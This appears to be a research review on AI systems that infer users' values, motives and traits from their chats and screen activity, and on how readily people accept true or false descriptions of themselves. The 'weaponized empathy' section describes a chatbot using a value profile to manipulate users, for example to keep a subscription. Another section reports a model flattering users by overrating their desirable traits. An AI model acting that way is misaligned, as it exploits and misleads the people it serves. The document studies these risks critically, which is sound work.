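Before participants saw any output, they answered up to ten questions of the form "I show more [value] toward [one person or group] than [another]". The system chose the comparisons but put the two in random order, so the wording didn't reveal what it had inferred. Among the responses that took a side, 71.2% matched the system's inference, compared with about half expected from random answers.

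Participants answered before seeing the model's explanations, so the explanations can't have influenced their answers. The questions covered only each person's largest statistically significant differences, and the 71.2% agreement rate excludes neutral answers. Participants who took a side still disagreed with the system almost three times in ten, even on these relatively easy comparisons.

Some of the differences may also have been flukes. Comparing each pair of relationships on ten values takes 60 comparisons for a person with four chat logs. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if she behaved identically with everyone. Picking the largest differences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

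Koo and colleagues defend the selection by arguing that people are poor judges of subtle differences in how they come across. If a participant had disagreed with the system about a small difference, nobody could have told which was wrong. This is a fair reason to leave small differences out of the test, but it also means a system has little basis for presenting them to users as facts.

The ratings also reproduced Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values were positively correlated (0.26 on average), and opposite values were negatively correlated (−0.17 on average). This pattern may partly come from the model's knowledge of the theory, because the prompt included Schwartz's definitions and had Gemma rate all ten values in one reply.

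### Evidence that users can open

In *Value Faces*, users could click a point in a chart to read the conversation behind it and the model's one-sentence reason for each rating. Several participants revised their views of themselves after reading this evidence. One woman was surprised to see high self-direction in her chats with her boss, then read the messages and realized how much freedom he gave her to choose her own path. A man whose profiles contradicted some of his earlier answers read the chats and said he had not been thinking of all his conversations with those people.

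Other participants used the same links to catch mistakes. One man rejected a low score for universalism in chats with his mother because the model had taken a joke literally. The model interpreted another man's hard work on a group task as concern for the group's welfare, but he said he "just wanted to get things done." In a third case, apparently threatening religious language was a running joke about *The Exorcist*, accompanied by photos the model couldn't see.

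Evidence links show only what the system has read. One participant phoned his father about anything important, and another did much of his talking by voice on Discord. The man who accepted the low score for national security had no message to open, because the model had based the score on the absence of messages about it. Users have to fill such gaps from memory, so a system should probably state what it hasn't seen as well as what it has.

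Participants often treated a misread conversation as an isolated error and still trusted the overall profile. That is reasonable if the errors point in different directions and cancel out. But a model that takes affectionate teasing between friends literally will make the same mistake repeatedly, and averaging won't remove it. The user would need to correct how the model interprets teasing in that friendship, as well as the individual rating. The *Value Faces* dashboard didn't let users correct either one.

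Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, in which 18 regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences from their own histories, each linked to the original messages. Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate, but the system had mistaken a detail in a pasted job description for a fact about the applicant. It had also treated a single request as a habit, and the person who made the request wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

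### What a changed mind shows

When someone revises her view of herself after reading a model's explanation, she may have learned something or merely been persuaded. The cases in these studies differ in how well they support either reading. In two of them, the participant could check the explanation against evidence independent of the model's conclusion. The participant who had misread a survey question could check its wording, and the woman with the easygoing boss could compare the messages with her own memories of work.

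The man who gave up his 5 for national security learned no new fact of that kind, because he already knew that he hadn't discussed the subject with a chatbot. He read a fluent sentence in his own voice saying that he didn't think about national security, but the same may be true of many things that people value and take for granted.

Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, describe such on-the-spot revisions as "a clear instance of automation bias". That is plausible, but not clear in every case. The man may have first answered 5 because it seemed respectable, then revised it to a more honest score. He himself remarked that people use surveys to make themselves feel better. Nobody can say which score was right without a third source of evidence, such as a later choice that tested how much he cared.

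People's feeling that a profile is accurate doesn't prove that it is. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* by Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), 33 people received one personality profile from a guided conversation with a language model and another from a standard questionnaire. They rated the two as equally accurate, although the scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait.

Researchers could learn more by asking people again a few weeks later, when the explanation is no longer in front of them. They could also write equally fluent reasons for a score they know is wrong, as in controlled tests of false descriptions. Participants in *AI and My Values* easily spotted most of the answers written to oppose their views, but those answers came with no argument that they were true.

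The national security case also suggests asking for the user's view before showing the inference. If he hadn't already written down a 5, we wouldn't know that he changed his mind. A deployed assistant that showed him the 2 and its reasoning without first recording his own answer would have logged his reply as an ordinary confirmation. Yun and colleagues recommend prompts such as "tell me what you think first" as a form of deliberate friction, along with reasons against an inference, signs of uncertainty and links to the messages behind it. Asking first takes more of the user's time, so it may suit important values better than routine ones.

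### Weaponized empathy

By the end of Yun and colleagues' study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to steer her or get information from her. The same memory and personalization that make an assistant helpful would make this possible. For example, a chatbot that knows a user values loyalty could remind her of it when she is about to cancel her subscription.

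Yun and colleagues argue that people are less able to defend themselves against manipulation by a chatbot than by another person. People have some practice reading each other's motives, but a chatbot's objectives come from training that its users can't inspect. Even participants who read the model's reasoning couldn't tell whether it served their interests. Proposed remedies include separating supportive messages from suggestions and letting users see what a message is meant to achieve. A manipulative operator would have little reason to adopt either voluntarily.

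The study didn't test the danger, since Day had no hidden aim. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) analysed a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. Successful persuasion was associated with compatible values at the start and growing alignment during the exchange. This is a correlation found in public arguments between people, who may simply start to express similar values as they come to agree.

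*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Further training for persuasion raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting raised it by up to 27%. Personalization had a smaller effect than either. This suggests that a chatbot doesn't need a value profile to be persuasive, at least about politics. The finding may not hold when a chatbot tries to persuade someone about her own values, because she has no outside facts to check the claim against.

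*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalized and generic appeals for charitable donations. Personalized appeals raised more money in only one of its two studies, and appeals personalized for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. If the same holds for values, mistakes in a user's profile would make manipulation less effective, and a user who corrected them would make the profile more useful to anyone who wanted to influence her.

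## Studies of people shown the motives and traits inferred from their records

Emails, screenshots and old chats can support simple statements about a person, such as "she is applying for a grant", and more probing ones, such as "she puts off work that other people will judge". Several research groups have used software to generate both kinds from people's own records, then asked those people whether the statements were right. Most of the studies had no questionnaire to compare the statements with, so the evidence is mostly people's own ratings.

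### Statements with a confidence score

A general user model (GUM) is a growing list of written statements about a person, each with a confidence score. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built such models from any activity on a person's computer.

The software starts from observations, which are factual records such as "a friend's wedding invitation was on the screen". A language model turns these into propositions and gives each a confidence score. For example, it gives 1.0 to the proposition that the user has an invitation, because the screen showed it, and 0.4 to its guess that he needs to rent a suit. For each proposition, the software also stores its reasoning, the supporting observations and an estimate of how soon the proposition will become outdated.

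When something new happens, the software looks up related propositions and may rewrite them. In one example, a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing (confidence 6 out of 10) and later sends some to a colleague during a meeting (also 6). The model merges these into the proposition that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10. The second observation is good evidence that he likes recipes, but the merged proposition has a higher confidence than either original even though it makes a stronger claim.

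In the main test, 18 people fed their last 200 emails to a GUM running on Llama 3.3 70B, and each judged ten of its propositions. They called 76% accurate, including every proposition with the highest confidence. To see how well confidence matched these judgements overall, Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the participant called the proposition accurate and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that couldn't look up related older propositions scored 0.36.

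Looking things up clearly helped, but the Brier score of 0.17 was only slightly better than the 0.18 a system would have scored by giving every proposition, true or false, a confidence of 0.76. In a second study, five people let the software watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5.

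Most of the error came from confidence scores that were too low. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence, since an overconfident model may act on inferences that are wrong. But if the software used these scores to decide what to check with the user, it would ask about many inferences that were already right and miss some wrong ones with high scores. One participant, for example, found propositions about their interests that came from a phishing email and had fairly high confidence scores.

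Newer systems still rely on unchecked propositions. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, used the GUM method in Coco, a desktop agent that offers help unprompted, and they note that users don't confirm the propositions. Coco learns from whether people welcome or dismiss its offers. During a week with ten users, its F1 score for offering help at the right moments rose from 0.20 to 0.52. But a user can accept well-timed help for months while the propositions behind it stay wrong. Shao and colleagues recommend that deployed versions let users inspect, edit and reset what the agent has learned.

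### From what people do to why they do it

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that models like GUM mostly record what a person does, which they see as a case of Kleinberg and colleagues' inversion problem. Their method tries to infer motives by grouping observations in several layers.

The running example is Amy, a researcher who uses ChatGPT to edit a paper. The bottom layer holds observations, such as Amy asking for a more theoretical draft and then rejecting the result as pretentious. For the next layer, a language model searches one chat, or one day of computer use, for observations that recur or conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. In Amy's case, it proposes that she wants to write faster with AI, but that its prose clashes with her own voice. The top layer repeats the process across chats or days, and the model infers that Amy wants to show theoretical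 sophistication and worries about seeming inaccessible.

An observation can support several motives, so the result is a web rather than a tree. Each final statement, which Zhao and colleagues call an insight, lists the situations it applies to and links to everything beneath it.

This lets the software connect things that have no topic in common. One participant checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in competitive programming and the salaries of his peers. The software inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew he did all three things but had never connected them. A GUM, which retrieves propositions with similar wording, would probably not have connected them either.

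Nine graduate students and research assistants in computer science recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated equal numbers of insights and GUM propositions drawn from their own recordings, giving 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Statement to agree or disagree with | Insights | GUM propositions |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| It reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do | 1.17 | −0.37 |

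Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights were deeper without being less accurate. The gain in depth is large and clear, but the claim about accuracy is weaker. The insights scored 0.42 points lower on accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant in their main test (p = 0.08) but was significant in another test of the same ratings (p = 0.04). With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy, and the best estimate is still that there was one.

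Some of the mistakes may come from the model's instructions, which are to look for tensions and contradictions and to return at least three insights each time, even for someone who had an uneventful week. One participant found the results "dramatized".

Another participant spent a lot of time cooking with friends. The software presented this as conflicting with his research and implied that the conflict was bad for him. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. He agreed that cooking competed with research but not that this was a problem. A yes-or-no check would have missed this distinction, because the insight combined a fact, a conflict and a judgement, and he rejected only the judgement.

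A third participant recorded her screen during spring break. Several of the insights inferred about her described her well for that week but not in general. More recordings from the same holiday wouldn't have helped. A travel program with records only of a woman's trips to see her mother in hospital would make a similar mistake.

### An agent that acts on motives

Zhao and colleagues also built Dawn, an agent that uses insights to decide what help to offer. It inferred motives from three days of a person's screen activity, picked out tasks from the final day, and proposed actions for each task using the two most relevant insights. A baseline agent used facts about the task instead of insights.

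One woman was writing a report on AI and social media. The baseline offered to draft an outline. Dawn had inferred that the woman switched to social media when her work felt uncertain, so it offered to split the report into small steps with clear end points and scheduled breaks.

Twelve new participants, all students, rated 140 proposed actions for 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated Dawn's proposals significantly higher than the other set for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84, a statistically significant difference). Both sets averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness, so attention to motives didn't make the proposals less practical. Agents then tried to carry out a sample of the actions and completed 72%. Participants rated the quality of the work slightly below neutral.

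The higher score doesn't show that the inferred motives were true. Small steps and scheduled breaks would help many students with a long report, whatever their reasons for turning to social media. Zhao and colleagues could have tested whether the motives' accuracy mattered by giving Dawn the insights about a different participant. If its proposals had still scored around 4.60, the benefit would have come from thinking about motives in general rather than from understanding the person.

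The procedure also did not have users confirm a motive before Dawn built proposals on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and suggest letting users edit proposals. But someone who edits a proposal may never notice the motive behind it. For example, the woman with the report could delete the scheduled breaks, and Dawn could still treat her as someone who flees from hard work.

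### Why a motive is harder to check than a habit

A person can check the statement "you booked the cheapest flight three times" against her receipts. But if she is told "you book cheap flights because you feel guilty about spending money on yourself", she can compare that only with her own explanation, which is also an inference and may be wrong.

Participants in the five-person screen study could quickly name the website or file behind a factual proposition. They found it harder to work out why the software had inferred that they were unhappy at work or that they prioritized one colleague over the others, even though they marked such statements as correct. One participant didn't want to see any propositions about ability, true or not.

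Links to evidence become less helpful as inferences build on one another. A GUM proposition links to a few observations, but a top-layer insight is based on other insights, which are based on days of observations. The user may accept every observation as accurate, as the man who cooked with friends did, and still not know whether the motive follows from them.

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) gives a rough measure of how agreement falls as statements become more abstract. Twenty employees of one organization filled in a 92-item questionnaire about how they communicate at work. OpenAI's o1 model then answered the same items from 90 days of their chats and meeting transcripts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's answers matched the employees' exactly 23.8% of the time and differed by 1.39 points on average. That is a poor match, since always answering 3 would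 have been off by only 1.2 points on average if the employees' answers had been spread evenly over the scale.

The model did better at ranking each person's traits from strongest to weakest. Its accuracy varied a lot between items. The average difference was half a point or less for an item about not taking anger out on others, but could exceed two points for one about whether a person's conversations always involve something important.

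Some of the agreement about anger arose because the software scored a trait as absent when the model found no examples of it. Yun and colleagues had also seen this kind of inference from missing evidence. It happened to give the right answer here because most people don't think of themselves as angry at work.

Participants wrote down their own answers before seeing the two sets of scores side by side, with excerpts from their messages. When they disagreed with the model and reached a decision, they kept their own score in about 66% of cases, settled on something in between in 20%, and adopted the model's score in 14%.

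Cases where people accepted the model's view of them over their own are hard to interpret. One participant saw examples of well-organized messages and decided that he or she had been too self-critical. But the model tended to overrate desirable traits, and on average it rated people's precision 1.69 points higher than they did themselves. People may have found its corrections easy to accept because they were flattering.

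The excerpts could also mislead about the person even when they showed behaviour accurately. One employee talked a lot in meetings and wrote carefully structured messages. The employee said, though no transcript would have shown it, that talking a lot didn't mean feeling comfortable and that the structure took effort and was a way of looking professional.

### What an accuracy rating leaves out

Participants in these studies called roughly three-quarters of the propositions about them accurate, similar to the 77.2% that Monteiro and colleagues found for inferences from ChatGPT histories. These percentages measure the share of true inferences only if people reliably reject false ones.

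Suppose, for illustration, that people accept 95% of true statements about themselves and some fraction f of false ones. If t is the share of statements that are true, then

share rated accurate = 0.95 × t + f × (1 − t)

A rating of 77.2% means that about 79% of the statements were true if f is 10%, but only 49% if f is 60%. Researchers can't tell which case applies without measuring f.

Shaikh, Zhao and Monteiro showed people only statements that software had derived from their own records. Measuring how often people accept false statements about themselves would require mixing some in with the real ones. There is good reason to worry that people accept them often, since participants in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) generally found fictitious predictions about themselves convincing.

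The problem is probably worse for motives than for facts. A computer science student would immediately reject "you are applying for nursing jobs". But some of the insights in Zhao and colleagues' study were that a person seeks outside confirmation despite knowing the answer, or delays important applications until the deadline, and many of the other students might have accepted these too. Researchers could test this by swapping insights between participants without telling them, and counting how many accept the swapped ones.

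Shang and colleagues included a comparison of this kind for messages, but not for the profiles themselves. Participants ranked three replies to each of ten workplace situations without knowing where the replies came from. They ranked the reply based on their inferred profile and excerpts first 42.5% of the time, and the reply based on their own questionnaire answers first 25% of the time. A generic reply, written with no information about them, came first 32.5% of the time, close to the one third expected by chance. Leaving out the generic reply would have made the inferred profile seem much more personal than it was.

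Decoys would show whether a person's "yes" depends on the statement's content. But she could still be wrong about her own motives, and then her rejection of a true insight would count against the software.

### True and still unwelcome

Monteiro and colleagues also asked people how they felt about what they read. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, adapts the GUM method to chat histories. GPT-4.1 Mini extracted facts from up to 100 recent conversations per person, and GPT-5.1 drew inferences from them.

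On average, the software drew about 411 inferences per person from 208 messages. Each participant rated about 12 of them. Participants chose half of these, and the software picked the other half from the inferences it scored as most sensitive. The percentages therefore describe a selection that leans towards striking and private inferences, not everything the software inferred.

The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was about 4 out of 5, and one man compared the experience to reading a journal. Even so, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

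Inaccuracy explains only part of the discomfort. Of the 215 inferences, 22 (10.2%) were wrong and made participants uncomfortable, and another 15 (7%) made them uncomfortable although they were accurate. One of these 15 drew on legal records related to a participant's gender identity, which felt to them like a violation in the current political climate. Another participant didn't want anyone to learn about unpublished research.

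Participants also thought 23 accurate inferences weren't worth keeping. Some people used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to keep conclusions about their families. One accepted an inference about her planning habits but couldn't see why any system would need it.

People were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Average comfort was 3.17 for intrusive inferences they expected and 1.74 for those they found surprising. Here people objected more to how the software could have inferred something than to what it had inferred. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she saw that it had inferred she might be socially isolated.

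Stating an inference can therefore upset someone who would never have noticed it otherwise. This is a reason to choose carefully which inferences to state and when, particularly if the system could do the job without them. The risk of upset is a weak argument for withholding inferences altogether, because the system would still have drawn them and the user would have had no chance to object.

### Correction and restriction

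Participants wanted the system to revise or withdraw wrong inferences. They would let it keep accurate inferences that they considered private, but wanted it to limit who used them and for what. Some also wanted inferences drawn from one task to expire when the task was done.

Users who can answer only "yes" or "no" can't indicate whether an inference is wrong or just unwelcome. Suppose a travel assistant infers that a woman books aisle seats because of a medical condition and asks her whether that's right. She may press "no" because the inference is false, or because it is true but private. If the assistant treats every "no" as a correction, it will conclude that she has no such condition and may give her a window seat. If she presses "yes" to keep her aisle seat, the assistant may take that as permission to tell the airline about her condition.

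Monteiro and colleagues modelled people's comfort with sharing an inference using their other ratings of it. Once the model included usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise and how meaningful the inference was, accuracy had little connection with comfort for any recipient. This supports asking users separately whether an inference is true and who may use it, because a user who confirms the inference has told the system almost nothing about who may use it.

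A user can check whether a correction worked by reading the new statement, but she has to trust the company to honor a restriction on sharing, because the statement looks the same whether or not an advertiser has a copy. Commercial assistants often let users delete stored memories, which doesn't suit someone who wants the assistant to remember her condition and tell nobody.

### Who may use an inference

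Participants rated three possible uses of each inference on a scale from 1 to 5: by the AI platform to improve later conversations, by advertisers to choose advertisements, and by outside tools to act on the person's behalf, for example by drafting an email.

| Inferences | AI platform | Advertisers | Outside tools that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
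| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

The gap between the platform and everyone else was the largest effect in these ratings. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the platform. They had chosen to deal with it and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with advertisers. Several people feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health problem or trouble managing time.

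These numbers probably overstate how comfortable people in general would be. Participants had to upload their chat histories to a research tool, which the most cautious users would have refused to do. Each question also paired a recipient with a purpose, such as an advertiser with advertising, so nobody can tell which of the two people minded. One participant said that advertisements bothered her less than a chatbot that quietly changed how it talked to her.

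The low score for tools that act is the least certain. About half of the participants didn't clearly distinguish such tools from advertisers, and one had to ask what the term meant. Those who understood it wanted to approve each action, at least at first. Monteiro and colleagues doubt this would work for long, because earlier research on app and device permissions suggests people can't keep up with a request for every action.

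## Experiments in which people are given a false description of themselves

Researchers can measure false acceptance directly by writing a description that isn't based on the person who reads it. Bertram Forer did this with 39 students in his introductory psychology class (*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer, 1949). He gave them a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, which came largely from a newsstand astrology book.

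The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. All but five gave it a 4 or a 5. The students then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average they accepted 10.2 of the 13.

| Statement (shortened) | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to be critical of yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You prefer some change and variety | 37 | 1 | 1 |
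| You pride yourself on thinking independently | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| Security is one of your major goals | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Some of your aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Most of these statements were probably true, but Forer objected that they are true of nearly everyone, since people differ mainly in how strong a trait is and how it compares with their other traits. At least 26 students must have accepted both the statement about security and the one about variety, although the two belong to opposing groups of Schwartz values. A person can consistently want both. But an assistant that had asked these students only about security would plan very different holidays for them from one that had asked only about variety, even though they would have confirmed the value each assistant asked about.

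The system should therefore ask users which values matter more to them. Almost every traveller cares about price, but many don't care about it more than comfort.

The students' ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire 4. Forer concluded that people's overall judgments are more misleading than their judgments of single statements. If a user approves a page of inferred values, a system shouldn't count that as confirmation of each one.

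Forer didn't give any students a sketch based on their own answers, so his experiment can't show whether they would have preferred a real one.

### Made-up predictions from an AI

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* reports a similar experiment involving AI. Its 238 participants completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. They then read made-up predictions about their future investing, which supposedly came from an AI system, their star sign and their personality. A random half received positive predictions and the rest negative ones.

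In the statistical model in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the baseline participant rated the validity of a positive AI prediction at 5.1 out of 7. Ratings of negative predictions were 1.19 points lower, just below the middle of the scale. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, and personality psychology scored about the same. People with a more analytic thinking style were not detectably more sceptical. Participants also found positive predictions more personalized, reliable and useful, and the paper suggests that such predictions fit their hopes and their picture of themselves.

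These ratings can't be used to estimate how often people would accept false descriptions of their values, because nobody could yet know how the participants' investments would turn out, whereas a traveller has some idea of what she cares about. The preference for good news probably applies to values too. People will confirm "you care about others" more readily than "you care about status", so if a system's users confirm both equally often, it has probably been less accurate about the first.

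### Opinions that people never gave

Choice blindness experiments give people a false record of something they have just chosen or said. Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran the first one in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

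A preference between two strangers' faces may not matter much to anyone. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used moral opinions instead. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email.

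The original statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which came off when the participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard. This exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the participant's own ratings. The experimenter asked the participant to read out and discuss three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up each answer in a question of the form "so you do agree that...?"

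Participants accepted about 53% of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Just over half argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, by the unanimous judgement of independent raters who didn't know the original answers and read transcripts of what participants had said.

The experimenter's question is very close to a check, but the evidence behind it was much stronger than an AI system's inference. Participants saw what looked like their own answer in their handwriting, and they had good reason to trust it. A traveller who reads "you seem to care more about price than comfort" knows that the program is guessing, which should make her more willing to object. But Hall's participants had stated the opposite view only minutes earlier, while the traveller may never have compared price with comfort and so may have no earlier answer that contradicts the statement.

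### Whether the new opinion lasts

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, moved the experiment to a tablet and followed people for a week. Participants marked their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then shifted two of their answers across the midpoint. An experimenter went over the two altered answers and two unaltered ones with each participant, who could change any of them by pressing a button. Participants accepted 51.6% of the alterations in the first experiment (140 people) and 49.6% in the second (232 people).

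Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of answers that were then on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original answer.

| Type of answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
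| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row probably overstates the effect of the false answers, because people who accepted an alteration were less confident of their opinion to begin with and might have changed it more anyway. A fairer comparison is between all altered answers and all unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. Minutes later, the altered answers had moved further towards the false position than the unaltered ones, by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. After a week, the differences had shrunk to about 5 and 7 points.

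Half of the participants only had to restate each answer, while the other half also had to give reasons. Among those who accepted an alteration, giving reasons increased the immediate shift by about 10 points. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people persuade themselves with their own arguments. That is plausible, but across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, giving reasons added only about 3 points, and the difference wasn't significant in either experiment. People who gave reasons also corrected more alterations (53% against 44% in one experiment and 56% against 46% in the other), but these differences weren't significant either. Explaining an answer may help some people notice an alteration and make others more committed to it. A system that asks for a user's reasons should probably do so before it shows its inference.

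*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, did not find the changes in voting intentions that earlier Swedish research had reported. It did find that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration. An assistant could therefore ask how sure the user is and treat a hesitant "yes" as weak evidence.

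### Machines that judge moods and personalities

People might be quicker to doubt a machine's judgement than a record of their own answers. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, tested this by having 12 people write on a web page about three events that had recently affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter moved as they typed. The page described the gauge as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative the writing was, but it responded at random to words of more than four letters.

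People gave the gauge a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing cheerful words. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and took this as a sign that it understood the words. Others excused its mistakes, for example by saying that they had not written enough. A few believed that it had detected feelings that their words did not express.

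The median is only a rough indication, because there were 12 users and four of them tried versions that the researchers were still adjusting. A random gauge will also sometimes be right, and a sad person who sees it fall isn't wrong to call that reading accurate. The users' failed tests are more informative. People tend to look for cases where a system works, and some will occur even if the system is random. A traveller will make the same mistake if she tests an inferred value by recalling a few cheap purchases instead of looking for occasions when she paid extra.

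*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports an experiment in which 64 participants received real readings from a sensor that measures the skin's electrical activity. The system described the readings as signs of being "alert and engaged" to some people and "stressed" to others, and gave a third group no interpretation. These descriptions significantly influenced what people thought they were feeling, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged access to their emotions. The same risk exists when a program describes what three cheap bookings show about a user, because "you are careful with money" and "you deny yourself comfort" both fit the bookings.

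People can defer similarly to personality profiles inferred from their own social media posts. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015) showed participants such profiles, which also described their values. Participants found the profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much. Springer and colleagues recount that people hesitated to correct a profile even when they disagreed with it. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am."

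The local newspaper Good Times reports that in *You Are What You Post*, 17 of the 18 volunteers thought the algorithm had captured their personality well. Some had rarely posted anything, and one was a little shocked that it worked so well on so few tweets. They seem to have been more impressed because the algorithm had so little evidence, when that should have made them more doubtful.

Warshaw and colleagues showed people genuine inferences, so their agreement may often have been justified. Their reluctance to edit the inferences is more troubling for transparent value inference, which depends on users correcting mistakes.

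Films offer a simpler test, since viewers can compare a displayed rating with their own memory. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) found that when users of a film recommender rated films again, they moved towards the predicted rating the system showed them, whether or not it was accurate. However, they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, users who rated a film again gave it the same rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the system displayed an accurate prediction. A simple choice between "like" and "dislike" also produced a positive bias. If a user agrees with a displayed inference, her answer doesn't show whether she consulted her own view or copied what she saw. Offering only "yes" and "no" may also get more agreement than a scale would.

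### When people notice

People are better at catching false statements about opinions they hold firmly. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, participants' average confidence was 70 out of 100 in the answers they corrected and 56 in the ones they failed to correct. In the second, the averages were 77 and 58. But people still miss some false statements about firm opinions. Hall's participants missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen one of the two ends of the scale.

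Larger discrepancies should also be easier to spot, but these experiments can't separate the effect of a larger discrepancy from that of a stronger opinion, because reversing an answer moves extreme ones further. A 9 becomes a 1, while a 6 only becomes a 4. Hall and colleagues point out that people with extreme views might have noticed no more than others if the trick had moved everyone's answer by the same distance.

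People who saw themselves as having strong convictions were no more likely to correct the alterations in Hall's experiment, and neither were politically involved people in Strandberg's. Participants in Strandberg's second experiment corrected more alterations if they did well on a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

The evidence that specific statements are easier to reject than general ones is weaker than one might expect. Hall's participants corrected 50% of reversals about current issues and 44% of those about general principles, but the difference was not reliable. Politically active people did notice more reversals when the statements concerned current issues. Specific wording may therefore help mainly those who have already thought about the subject.

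Answering first doesn't guarantee that people will notice a false description either, because everyone in the choice blindness experiments had answered first. The trick worked because the false answer replaced the real one. An honest system can show the user's first answer beside its inference, so that she doesn't have to remember it. She may still defer to the inference, as the participant who gave way on national security did.

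Saying yes had no consequences for participants in any of these experiments. People would probably read a check more carefully before an action that did have consequences, especially if the check stated them, as in "I'll choose the £62 flight, with nine hours overnight in Madrid." But Hall's and Strandberg's participants read each statement aloud to an experimenter who was waiting for an answer. A traveller who wants to finish booking before her train arrives may pay much less attention to a check.

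The acceptance rate of about half in the experiments on opinions is therefore a reason for caution, not an estimate of how often users of deployed assistants would accept a false description. It is close to the 52% at which a check stopped being worthwhile in the earlier made-up flight example.

A company could test its own checks without knowing what any user truly values. It could ask one random group whether price matters more to them than comfort, and another whether comfort matters more than price. If 75% of the first group and 60% of the second say yes, then at least

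0.75 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.35

or 35% of users would say yes to whichever version they saw. Their confirmations carry no information about which of the two matters more to them. The company should run this test without acting on the answers, since many users would be confirming something false.

### Whether a question creates its answer

So far, a false acceptance has meant that the user had one value and confirmed another, but sometimes she may have had no settled value for the statement to match. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic provided the classic evidence for this in 1971, using pairs of bets. One bet might offer a 90% chance of winning £10, and the other a 10% chance of winning £80. Many people who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People focus more on the chance of winning when they choose a bet, and more on the size of the prize when they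 price one. If the ranking depends on the question, neither answer simply reports a preference they already had.

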